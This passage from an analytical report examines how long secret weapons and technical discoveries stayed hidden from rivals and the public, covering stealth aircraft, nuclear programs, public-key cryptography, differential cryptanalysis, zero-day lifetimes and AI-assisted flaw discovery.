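| Aircraft | U-2 | 11 months | Radar | 4 years 9 months | Shot down |
| Aircraft | A-12 | Unknown | Unknown | 22 months, in part | Owner |
| Aircraft | Have Blue | Unknown | Unknown | At most 12 years 7 months | Unclear |
| Aircraft | F-117 | Unknown | Unknown | At most 5 years | Crash |
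| Aircraft | Tacit Blue | Unknown | Unknown | About 14 years | Owner |
| Aircraft | Bird of Prey | Unknown | Unknown | 5 or 6 years | Owner |
| Aircraft | RQ-180 | Unknown | Unknown | About 3 years | Press |
| Aircraft | First F-47 demonstrator | Unknown | Unknown | Under 2 years | Owner |
| Aircraft | Second F-47 demonstrator | Unknown | Unknown | 2 to 3 years | Owner |
| Satellites | Corona | At most 16 months | Unclear | No firm date | Unclear |
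| Satellites | NRO (agency) | Unknown | Unknown | 12 years 3 months | Press |
| Satellites | Hexagon | Under 8 years | Unclear | Under 8 years | Press |
| Satellites | Jumpseat | Unknown | Unknown | None | Press |
| Satellites | KH-11 | 14 months | Spy | 20 months | Press |
| Nuclear | Manhattan Project | None | Spies | 3 years | Use |
| Nuclear | First Soviet bomb test | 5 days | Air sampling | 25 days | Rival government |
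| Nuclear | Dimona reactor | 2 years | Spy planes, in part | 2 years | Press |
| Nuclear | Dimona weapons work | About 10 years | Unclear | 28 years | Insider |
| Nuclear | South Africa | 3 years | Satellites | 3 years, in part | Rival government |
| Nuclear | Iraq | 9 years | Defector, inspectors | 9 years | Defector, inspectors |
| Nuclear | Syria | 6 years | Spying, reportedly | 7 years | Rival government |
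| Nuclear | Natanz | At most 2 years | Unclear | 2 years | Exile group |
| Nuclear | Fordow | Under 3 years | Unclear | 3 years | Rival governments |
| Nuclear | Yongbyon centrifuges | Unknown | Unknown | Under 2 years | Owner |
| Biological | Soviet program | 16 years | Defector | About 19 years | Owner |
| Other | Stuxnet | At most 2 years 8 months | Use | 2 years 8 months | Use |
| Other | Glomar Explorer | At most 11 months | Press or police rumors | 8 months | Press |
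| Other | Ivy Bells | About 9 years | Spy | About 15 years | Press |
| Other | Yumen silos | Unknown | Unknown | 15 months | Satellites |
| Other | Hami silos | Unknown | Unknown | 4 months | Satellites |
| Other | Hanggin Banner silos | Unknown | Unknown | Under 3 months | Satellites |

The next table gives the range and median for each class, with the number of cases in parentheses. It uses the full figure for durations listed as "at most" or "under" a given length, so some of the medians are a little high.

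| Class | Hidden from rivals: range | Median | Hidden from the public: range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 11 months (1) | 11 months | Under 2 to 14 years (9) | About 5 years |
| Satellites | 14 months to 8 years (3) | 16 months | None to 12 years (4) | About 5 years |
| Nuclear | None to 10 years (9) | About 3 years | 25 days to 28 years (10) | 3 years |
| Biological | 16 years (1) | 16 years | 19 years (1) | 19 years |
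| Other | 11 months to 9 years (3) | 2 years 8 months | Under 3 months to 15 years (6) | About 1 year |
| All | None to 16 years (17) | 2 years 8 months | None to 28 years (30) | 3 years |

Rivals usually found out before the public did. They were first in 11 of the 16 cases that have dates for both, if American officials were telling the truth about Natanz. Their head start ranged from a few weeks to about 18 years. The median time to discovery is similar for the two groups, mainly because many of the head starts were short and the longest ones involved secrets that rivals also took many years to discover.

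Rivals learned of the programs from spies or defectors in six of the 12 cases where the route is reasonably clear, and from radar, cameras or air samplers in four. In five of the six spy and defector cases, the public found out at least six months after the rival did, and for Ivy Bells the gap was six years. Iraq is the exception because inspectors were working there openly by the time the defector's story could be checked.

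In the table's 30 cases, the public learned of the program from the press in eight and from the owner in seven. Use or an accident revealed the program in only four, but these include the U-2 and the atomic bomb. In another four, a rival government announced what it had found, so that government decided when the public learned of the program. No program in the table became public through a budget.

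Careless talk does not appear either, which is odd because FAS suggests that coworkers talking in insecure places is a major source of unauthorized disclosures. The Manhattan Project had many such leaks. Careless talk may mostly reveal fragments that nobody puts together, or it may help foreign intelligence services that never explain how they learned something.

These counts should not be read as odds. There are only 31 cases, chosen because good records exist, and most are American. Six were added in this section because each illustrates a particular route, and the three silo fields are hardly independent, since finding the first helped analysts find the others. Without those six, the public median is still three years, but no case remains in which private citizens or outside researchers found something by satellite. The figures for rivals are weaker still, because fourteen cases, including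 eight of the nine aircraft, have no date for a rival, and nuclear programs make up more than half of the rest.

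## Why do governments reveal secret weapons on purpose?

In seven of the 30 cases where the public found out about a secret program, the owner revealed it. Some owners had little left to protect. The Air Force, for example, unveiled Tacit Blue 11 years after the aircraft stopped flying. But governments also reveal weapons they still expect to use, often because a weapon nobody has heard of cannot deter anyone. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying, "There's no deterrence in a black program." However, revealing a weapon also helps a rival prepare for it.

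### When revealing a secret costs little

Most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after the enemy learns about them. Some may not, because they depend on a weakness that the enemy could repair, such as a flaw in its software. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), they point out that the enemy may not believe a government that simply claims to have one, and that proving the claim could show the enemy what to fix.

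Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a government is more willing to reveal a secret capability if it has, or could develop, another way to do the same job, and if it doubts that the rival can respond effectively. Scholars had mostly assumed that governments would keep such capabilities secret.

In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Moscow lied about how it happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing intercepted Soviet radio conversations. The release revealed to the Soviets that the United States was listening, but the United States had other ways to listen. New codes and procedures would also have been expensive for the Soviet air defense forces, which disliked change.

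The United States allegedly made the opposite choice about CANOPY WING, a program from the same period to disrupt the Soviet military's command system, including its control of nuclear weapons. It kept the program secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. However, the evidence for the program comes from East German intelligence, so if that evidence is accurate, the secret had already reached a Soviet ally.

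Long described the theory in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast interview. In a major war, he said, a government will use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. Long therefore thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds.

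### The submarine evidence

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at finding these submarines, and their movements gave it warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials also thought the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily, for instance by making their submarines quieter. Both conditions favored secrecy, and the Navy guarded the capability closely.

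John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, betrayed the secret to the Soviets, though the American public still did not know it. According to Long, the Soviets then radically changed their submarine program. They built missiles with a much longer range so their submarines could stay near home, protected by other Soviet forces. The United States took years to recover part of its tracking ability. The FBI did not arrest Walker until May 1985, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*.

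In the 1980s American admirals became much more open about hunting Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines, whatever they learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of American military and industrial strength too high to climb.

This is good evidence because the same government made different choices about similar capabilities against the same rival. Walker's part in the Soviet move toward home waters is less certain. By the usual account, Soviet engineers began work on the first of the longer-range missiles in 1964, about three years before he started spying. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a review of Green and Long's article, offers another explanation, which is that the Soviets had long preferred defense and better missiles let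 them act on that preference.

The Americans may also have been too confident in the 1980s. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of anti-submarine warfare, describes 1980 to 1990 as a period of "acoustic parity," when Soviet submarines were catching up in quietness. American overconfidence would still be consistent with the theory, because officials act on what they believe at the time. But the Soviet gains suggest another motive for openness, since a country loses little by revealing an advantage that is about to disappear.

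Allison and Herzog raised a different problem in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. Revealing a weapon may spread the technology. A rival may copy the weapon as well as defend against it, and so may countries that the owner was not trying to impress. The risk seems greatest when the hard part is finding out that the weapon is possible. It is smaller when a rival also needs years of engineering, as the Soviets did with stealth. They could read about American stealth research in 1975, but in 1984 the CIA thought they would probably not deploy their own stealth aircraft until the 1990s.

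### Making a rival spend money

Mahnken, who runs a defense research institute in Washington, sees disclosure as a way both to deter a rival and to influence its budget. Hiding a weapon delays the rival's response, while revealing it can provoke one, ideally one that is expensive and ineffective. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile to stop very fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Neither weapon was much use against the low-flying bombers that the United States deployed instead.

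A government may therefore also want to pretend it has a weapon that it lacks. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Air Force flew its few Bison bombers past in a way that made the fleet look much larger. In 1983 and 1984, the United States ran four tests of a missile meant to hit an incoming warhead. Mahnken recounts that the directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the directors left out the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

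The Pentagon then ended the deception, partly because America's reputation for technology would have suffered if the Soviets had discovered the bluff. A government's announcement of a new weapon is therefore weaker evidence than a crash or a captured document.

### Disclosure in a crisis

Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more hopeful than Long about revealing weapons during a crisis. They built a mathematical model of two hostile states bargaining with incomplete information about each other's strength, and found three situations in which a disclosure makes sense:

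- A much stronger state can show a new weapon instead of making a more direct show of force, provided that the weaker state notices and understands it.
- When the two are about equally strong and one is gambling, the other can reveal a weapon to make the gamble look worse.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can try to repair its reputation. On this reasoning, the study expected Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States in the following years because of its losses in Ukraine.

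The study illustrates these ideas mostly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it shows when disclosure could be rational but not how often it has worked. According to the study, disclosure could also escalate the crisis or give the rival time to prepare. Long's objection still applies, because even after a successful disclosure, the rival can fix its weaknesses and try again later.

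### The stealth announcement of 1980

On 22 August 1980, less than three months before a presidential election, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept. His statement, which appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft* (2006), said that the program had stayed secure for three years, but that more people had learned of it in recent months because the work was growing and Congress was debating a new bomber. After several leaks, he said, it was no longer "appropriate or credible" to deny that the program existed.

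The program had been less secure than Brown suggested. Stealth research began in the open. In June 1975 *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was paying three companies to study an aircraft that could evade radar. In September 1979 the reference book *Jane's All the World's Aircraft* described a single-seat Lockheed plane, built in Burbank, that was hard to detect by radar and had probably first flown in 1977. This was evidently Have Blue, the demonstrator that led to the F-117.

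The leaks Brown had in mind appeared in *Aviation Week* and the *Washington Post* and on ABC News between 11 and 14 August. General Richard Ellis, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers, urged the Pentagon to discredit the stories. Brown instead decided to confirm the program's existence but refuse to discuss the technology. On 4 September he told a congressional hearing that this had created a "firebreak" to stop the technical details from spreading (Burt, 1980, *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*, *New York Times*).

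Samuel Stratton, the Democrat who chaired the investigations subcommittee, replied that "protecting information by giving a little bit out is a strange strategy." Several members suspected a political motive. Republicans were attacking President Carter for canceling the B-1 bomber in 1977. Pentagon officials had also admitted that they briefed Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, before Brown's news conference, which looked to some members like an attempt to publicize a success. Robin Beard, a Republican, asked why Brown had waited until the day of the subcommittee's first hearing to order an investigation of the leaks. Brown and his deputy, William Perry, denied any political motive, and Brown said he had "absolutely no evidence" that the original leaks came from the Pentagon.

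Brown's reasons and his critics' suspicions are compatible. *Jane's* was already in libraries, so a denial would have achieved little. Mahnken adds that the F-117 would soon need a budget too large to hide easily. But if Brown only wanted a firebreak, he could have confirmed the program in two sentences. Instead he called stealth a "formidable instrument of peace" and said that it "alters the military balance significantly." This language would have helped Carter's campaign, but a government trying to impress Moscow might also have used it.

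The details of stealth seem to have stayed secret fairly well after Brown's disclosure. The public did not have good evidence of the F-117 until 1986, and its true shape stayed hidden until 1989. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. American intelligence may have helped by feeding the Soviets false technical information. Green and Long note that this kind of deception can let a government show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Nobody can know whether the details would also have stayed secret if Brown had said nothing.

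Green and Long's theory correctly predicts the disclosure. The United States had other ways to attack through Soviet air defenses, such as cruise missiles, and the Soviets would have needed many years to replace their national radar network. But officials said leaks were the main reason for the timing, and the theory barely covers secrets that are already leaking.

Brown's statement also changes the figure for how long Have Blue stayed secret. He confirmed flight tests two years and eight months after the plane first flew, and *Jane's* had described it 11 months before his statement. The upper limit of 12 years and 7 months is therefore much too high for how long its existence stayed secret, though not for its name or appearance. Using either earlier date lowers the median for aircraft from about five years to about three, but hardly changes the median for all programs.

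### The B-2

In October 1981 the Air Force announced that Northrop had won the contract to build the B-2 stealth bomber and named the main subcontractors, so the B-2 was never a black program in the way that the F-117 was. The Air Force still ranked security as the program's first priority, ahead of performance, schedule and cost, and secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the price.

Soviet intelligence obtained some of the technology anyway. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes, another defense company, had sold the Soviets information about the bomber's radar. In 1984 it arrested a Northrop engineer for allegedly trying to sell them more.

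Congress wanted to know what it was paying for, and some members thought the Pentagon was using secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In June 1986 the Air Force released a fact sheet that included the B-2 program's total cost. The Air Force displayed the first B-2 on 22 November 1988, twelve days after the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, and first flew it the following July.

The Air Force chose the day it unveiled the bomber but could not fully control what people saw. By the usual account, it kept the guests in front of the plane so that they could not see the engine exhausts at the back. But it had not closed the airspace, and *Aviation Week* hired a small plane and photographed the bomber from above.

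This case fits Holmes's suggestion that governments should reveal what a weapon can do and hide the technical data. Throughout the 1980s Soviet planners knew a stealth bomber was coming, and American officials hoped the Soviets would spend heavily on air defense in response. Soviet spending on air defense did rise by 8 percent a year after the F-117 entered service, according to Mahnken, but the Soviets also had to worry about new American cruise missiles and the revived B-1.

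The public had known about the B-2 for nearly eight years before it flew, so by the measure used for the other aircraft, which starts at first flight, its existence was never secret. Counting from the 1981 contract to the 1988 unveiling would give seven years of secrecy, but that figure measures how long the government hid the finished aircraft from view.

### Secrets that get in the way

Governments also disclose weapons because secrecy makes them harder to build and use. Northrop had to vet a large workforce for the B-2 and give it secure buildings and computer networks. The Air Force spent $200 million on a new base for the F-117 at Tonopah. It could afford this for 59 small aircraft. But in 1987 it planned to buy 132 of the much larger B-2s, and it could hardly have hidden that fleet for long.

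Armed forces also need to practice with their weapons. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that the army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made hardly any difference in the war with Prussia that followed. The need to train in daylight was one reason the United States revealed the F-117 in 1988.

Secrecy can also keep a weapon out of military plans. Even in classified war games, many players are not cleared to know about every secret program. One American war gamer told Green and Long that secret weapons appear as "magic pixie dust," meaning players must trust that they exist and will work. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used the F-117 to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal it.

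These pressures grow as a program gets bigger, but officials still have some choice over when to disclose it. They can put up with the inconvenience for another year or wait for a better political moment, as they did with the F-117 until after the 1988 election. President Johnson also partially disclosed the A-12 in an election year.

### What an acknowledgment date can measure

The date a government acknowledges a weapon often reflects a decision to reveal it, not how long the secret could have lasted. The Air Force could probably have hidden Tacit Blue for years longer, but Brown probably had weeks at most before reporters established that stealth aircraft existed, if they had not already done so. Although the government chose to disclose both secrets, the time to disclosure greatly underestimates how long the first could have lasted and is about right for the second.

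Seven of the programs became public because their owners revealed them, so the time they were hidden from the public is a minimum for how long they could have stayed secret. Estimating how much longer each secret might have lasted would require knowing what reporters and rivals had already found and whether they were getting closer.

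## How long before rivals built or discovered the same thing?

A government's lead over rivals can end before its secret gets out, or last long afterward. In the 1970s, academics worked out public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had already discovered and classified, but the public did not learn until 1997 that the British had been first. The United States announced in 1980 that it could build stealth aircraft, but China did not fly a stealth fighter until 2011.

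### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the only key that can decrypt it.

James Ellis, a researcher at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible. According to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis took his inspiration from an unnamed wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories. That researcher had suggested that the person receiving a message could add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. Ellis's own scheme relied on enormous tables and was useless in practice. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical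 method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. (Schneier dates Ellis's work to 1960, apparently a misprint, since The Aperiodical dates his two papers to 1970.)

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method very similar to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman came up with essentially the same method as Cocks, which is now called RSA after their initials. The academics were six years behind GCHQ on the general idea, four years behind on RSA and two years behind on Williamson's method.

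GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it began to publish its old papers on the internet. Ellis had died a few days before the first paper came out. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ had kept Cocks's work secret for 24 years, but the same method had been public for the last 20 of them.

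GCHQ's lead seems to have been worth very little while it lasted. Schneier argues that GCHQ understood the mathematics but not why it mattered. An army sends keys down its chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, but the academics were thinking about businesses and private citizens, who do. The first American military device to use the technique, a secure telephone, appeared only in the 1980s. The NSA has sometimes claimed that it had the idea too, but Schneier could not tell whether it had the idea before hearing of it from the British or the press.

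### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the two results in each pair. The comparison cancels out much of the effect of the unknown key, so the attacker can predict which differences should appear unusually often. The attacker can then use the pairs that match the prediction to work out parts of the key.

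A team at IBM knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack," according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the team. The team was designing DES, the cipher that the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977, and strengthened it against the attack. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, because it had concluded after talks with the NSA that publishing them would reveal the attack and weaken America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. The NSA therefore knew of the method by the time of those talks, and may have known earlier.

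Academics noticed that IBM was hiding something, and many suspected that the designers had built a secret weakness into DES. Some worked out several of the design rules by studying the published tables, but academics did not find the attack until several researchers came across it at around the same time. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), dated 19 July, showed that a half-length version of DES could be broken in a few minutes on a personal computer.

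FEAL, a weaker cipher than DES, probably explains when academics discovered the attack. Biham and Shamir wrote in the preface to their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that FEAL had prompted the first version of their attack. The method was hard to discover by studying DES because IBM had designed DES to resist it. Breaking the full cipher this way takes more than 100 trillion chosen messages. The secret lasted only a few more years once academics had FEAL to practice on.

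IBM and the NSA kept the method to themselves for 14 to 16 years, much longer than GCHQ kept its lead. Coppersmith had helped design DES and admitted to strong opinions about it, but DES's resistance to the method supports his account. IBM's prior knowledge of the method stayed secret a little longer, until Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir shortly before their book went to press.

These intervals measure how far behind academics were, and academics publish what they find. A Soviet codebreaker who discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980 would have kept it secret, as the NSA did. The lead over rival governments could therefore have been much shorter than 14 years, but not much longer, because after 1990 those governments could read about the method.

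### Undisclosed software flaws

Intelligence agencies collect zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the program's maker, to break into computers. An agency that holds one has a lead until somebody else finds the same flaw. Researchers can measure how often that happens because there are enough zero-days to study, but they can't calculate a rate from a single discovery such as public-key cryptography.

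The best-known measurement comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), published by the research organization RAND. A private research group, which RAND called BUSBY to hide its identity, supplied data on 207 zero-days and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The flaws were in products from 64 suppliers, most often Microsoft (55) and Linux (39). The group had bought only 4 percent of the flaws from outsiders. Writing an exploit usually took a month or less.

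The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. Over half were still unknown to the public when the study ended, so RAND accounted for them with a statistical method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

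In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7 percent of the flaws that the group was holding. The figure was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over all 14 years. At a steady 5.7 percent a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, much longer than the average life of 6.9 years. The gap is probably due in part to how RAND counted. The 5.7 percent is a median across one-year periods, and each period included flaws that the group found partway through, so outsiders had less than a year to find those.

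RAND could not identify any type of flaw that reliably lasted longer than others, probably because the sample was too small. A bigger problem for estimating what rivals know is that the study compared a private collection with public knowledge, so a flaw that Russian intelligence had also found and kept secret would count as undiscovered. The chance that some rival finds a given flaw must be higher than 5.7 percent a year, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much higher.

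*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, estimating that 12.7 percent of the flaws in its data had more than one discoverer. The share ranged from 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 percent for Android phones. For both products, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. These are not yearly rates, so they cannot be compared directly with RAND's. Flaws that people report to software makers may also be easier to find than those a specialist group keeps for attacks.

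An agency that relies on zero-days has to keep finding new ones. A separate RAND report estimated that maintaining at least five working cyberweapons would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody can predict how long the flaws they exploit will last.

### When many people search with similar AI models

AI systems that look for flaws have probably made the 2017 figures out of date. Researchers who run similar models on the same program tend to find the same flaws. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a flaw in Linux with the help of AI to treat it as already public. The kernel's security team has found that such flaws "surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day." Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports had made the private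 security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable," according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. This is a developer's impression, not a measurement, but it is well above the earlier estimates. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*.

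Lbath and colleagues also counted public records of software flaws and found 2.3 times as many in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. An agency might have expected such old flaws to stay undiscovered, since so many people had already missed them. It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI, because most records do not list the tool that found the flaw.

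Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested the overlap more directly, though that was not their main purpose. They had seven AI models search the core of a December 2025 version of Windows, then tried the resulting attacks on a version nine months newer. Of the 64 most serious findings, 54 no longer worked, and an update had repaired the same flaw in 48 of those cases. So for three quarters of the most serious findings, somebody else had found the flaw within nine months. The models could have learned of a fix from their training data for at most 27 of all 248 findings.

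The figures of three quarters in nine months and 5.7 percent a year measure different things, although the first sounds far worse for secrecy. Kim and colleagues ran most of their searches after Microsoft had released the fixes, and AI models may be best at finding the flaws that everyone else finds easily. The models also overlapped less with one another than the Linux developers' experience would suggest. Of the 70 distinct flaws they found that still worked on the newer version, only 16 turned up in more than one model's results. Often a model had inspected the function that contained the flaw and reported nothing there.

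A flaw that any public model can find probably won't stay secret for long now, but one that only an unreleased model can find may last longer, at least until public models catch up. No comparable study of a private collection appears to cover the period since AI systems became good at finding flaws, so RAND's yearly rate has no replacement.

### Atomic and hydrogen bombs

After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work, but the Soviet Union, Britain and China took between four and 19 years to test one. The table gives the dates usually cited. For hydrogen bombs, these are the dates of the first successful test of a two-stage design, in which an atomic explosion sets off a separate stage of fusion fuel.

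| Country | First atomic test | Time behind US | First hydrogen bomb test | Time behind US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | | 1 Nov 1952 | |
| Soviet Union | 29 Aug 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 22 Nov 1955 | 3 years |
| Britain | 3 Oct 1952 | 7 years 2 months | 8 Nov 1957 | 5 years |
| China | 16 Oct 1964 | 19 years 3 months | 17 June 1967 | 14 years 7 months |

In August 1953, the Soviet Union had also tested a simpler bomb that got some of its power from fusion. If that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead was only nine months.

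Historians disagree about how much the spies in the Manhattan Project shortened the American lead. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* compares two views. David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage saved it two to three years. Michael Gordin points out that Soviet scientists rechecked everything the spies sent, and thinks the information may have saved them no time, though it certainly spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's view seems more likely, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. If he is right, the American lead over the Soviet Union would have been six or seven years without the spies, about as long as the lead over Britain.

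The United States also gave away some of its lead by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, on 11 August 1945. General Groves hoped that a clear line between open and secret information would stop former workers and journalists from revealing more. The report left out many of the technical details, which he thought were the important secrets. But Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of the problems they had to solve, and Gordin concludes that Groves's critics were more right than he was.

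Limited access to uranium also protected the lead. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, so enriching enough uranium for the simplest kind of bomb would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union. Its own ore was good enough for making plutonium. A plutonium bomb is much harder to design, but Soviet spies had obtained the American design for one.

China's 19-year lag reflects its late start more than how well anyone kept the secret. By the usual account, its leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955, so the work took about nine years, with Soviet help for the first few. China then took only two years and eight months to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the United States had taken more than seven years. The Chinese had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and they already had the scientists and the plants.

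The Defense Science Board (1970) task force on secrecy drew a similar lesson. Its members included Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the American hydrogen bomb. The task force observed that Britain and China were not "long delayed" in developing hydrogen bombs, despite American and Soviet secrecy. It concluded that a capable group can rediscover some kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile, and that the government should therefore leave most research open and concentrate on protecting detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques.

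The task force exaggerated when it said that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. Ellis wrote his classified papers that same year, and four years later IBM and the NSA were keeping differential cryptanalysis secret. The task force's advice about manufacturing has held up better.

### Stealth aircraft

The theory behind stealth was never secret. By the usual account, Lockheed's engineers relied on equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962. After Harold Brown confirmed the American program in August 1980, every government also knew that such aircraft were possible.

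The first F-117 unit was ready for combat in October 1983. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, is usually said to have first flown in January 2011, 30 years after Brown's announcement, and to have entered service in 2017, more than 33 years after the F-117.

These figures exaggerate how hard stealth is to copy. In the 1980s, China's aircraft industry was too far behind to build any modern fighter. The J-20 is also a more ambitious aircraft than the F-117, which was slow and could not fight other planes. The F-22, a closer match, entered service in 2005, about 12 years before the J-20. On the other hand, China is widely reported to have had help, including stolen American designs and pieces of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. The Soviet Union also never put a stealth aircraft into service, though its aircraft industry was much stronger than China's in the 1980s.

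Either figure is long compared with the lead in cryptography, which ended along with the secret because any competent cryptographer could use differential cryptanalysis once academics had published it. A country that learned about stealth still had to make the radar-absorbing materials and build whole aircraft to very fine tolerances, and it could not learn how to do that from a photograph or a piece of wreckage.

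However, ideas do not always spread faster than hardware. IBM and the NSA stayed ahead in differential cryptanalysis for up to 16 years, while the Soviet Union matched the American hydrogen bomb in three. But once a rival thinks of the same secret idea, nothing else protects the owner's lead, and the owner may not find out. Washington learned within a month that it had lost its nuclear monopoly, because a plane had picked up dust from the Soviet test. The NSA would have had no such evidence if a codebreaker in Moscow had discovered differential cryptanalysis.

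## Can the lifetime of a secret be calculated?

The lifetime of a secret can be calculated only very roughly. The best-known formula gives a secret shared by 1,000 people an even chance of lasting 170 years if one past scandal is used to estimate how likely each person is to reveal it, but only three years if another is used. Officials who decide how long to classify something have mostly relied on guesses.

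### Expert guesses

In the summary of its report, the 1970 Defense Science Board task force doubted that classified information could stay secure for five years. It was less pessimistic in the main text, where it wrote that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information will stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but that nobody should rely on secrecy for more than one year when the information is vital. The two numbers are compatible because many secrets can last only one year even if the average is five.

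The task force did not explain how it arrived at its five-year estimate. Its members thought the Pentagon classified far too much and wanted to cut classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent, so a low estimate suited their case. Their best evidence was that the Soviet Union had quickly learned about the wartime work on the atomic bomb.

Vannevar Bush gave his more confident view to a meeting of newspaper editors in April 1948, 22 years before the task force. He may have had in mind people like Hanson Baldwin, a military journalist whom FAS quotes as claiming in 1946 that "no military secrets can long be kept." Bush's example of submarine detection refutes Baldwin, but one well-kept secret is little evidence of how long most secrets last.

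John Foster, the Pentagon research director who had asked for the task force's report, told a Senate hearing in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for how many years to keep a piece of equipment classified. The right number depended too much on technology, politics and the luck of each side's spies.

### Counting the people who know

Arvin Quist, a research scientist who became a classification specialist, proposed a formula in *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*. He suggested that officials keep count of the people who know a secret and consider declassifying it once there are too many. In his simplest case, the chance that someone deliberately gives the secret to a foreign government is the number of people who know it multiplied by a "disloyalty" constant. He set the constant at about one in 100,000, based on publicly reported cases of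 Americans with security clearances who became spies. A secret shared by 1,000 people would have a 1 percent chance of reaching a foreign government through a spy. Quist warned that his constants might be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the true figure could be from 0.1 to 10 percent.

Quist expected the risk from careless talk to grow faster than the number of people. A group of 1,000 contains 499,500 possible pairs of colleagues who might discuss their work where a stranger can hear, and doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Splitting the 1,000 into ten isolated groups leaves only 49,500 pairs, which supports keeping teams apart. But nobody on a large project talks to thousands of colleagues, and most strangers who overhear something will not pass it to a foreign government. Quist's estimates for these steps span several powers of ten.

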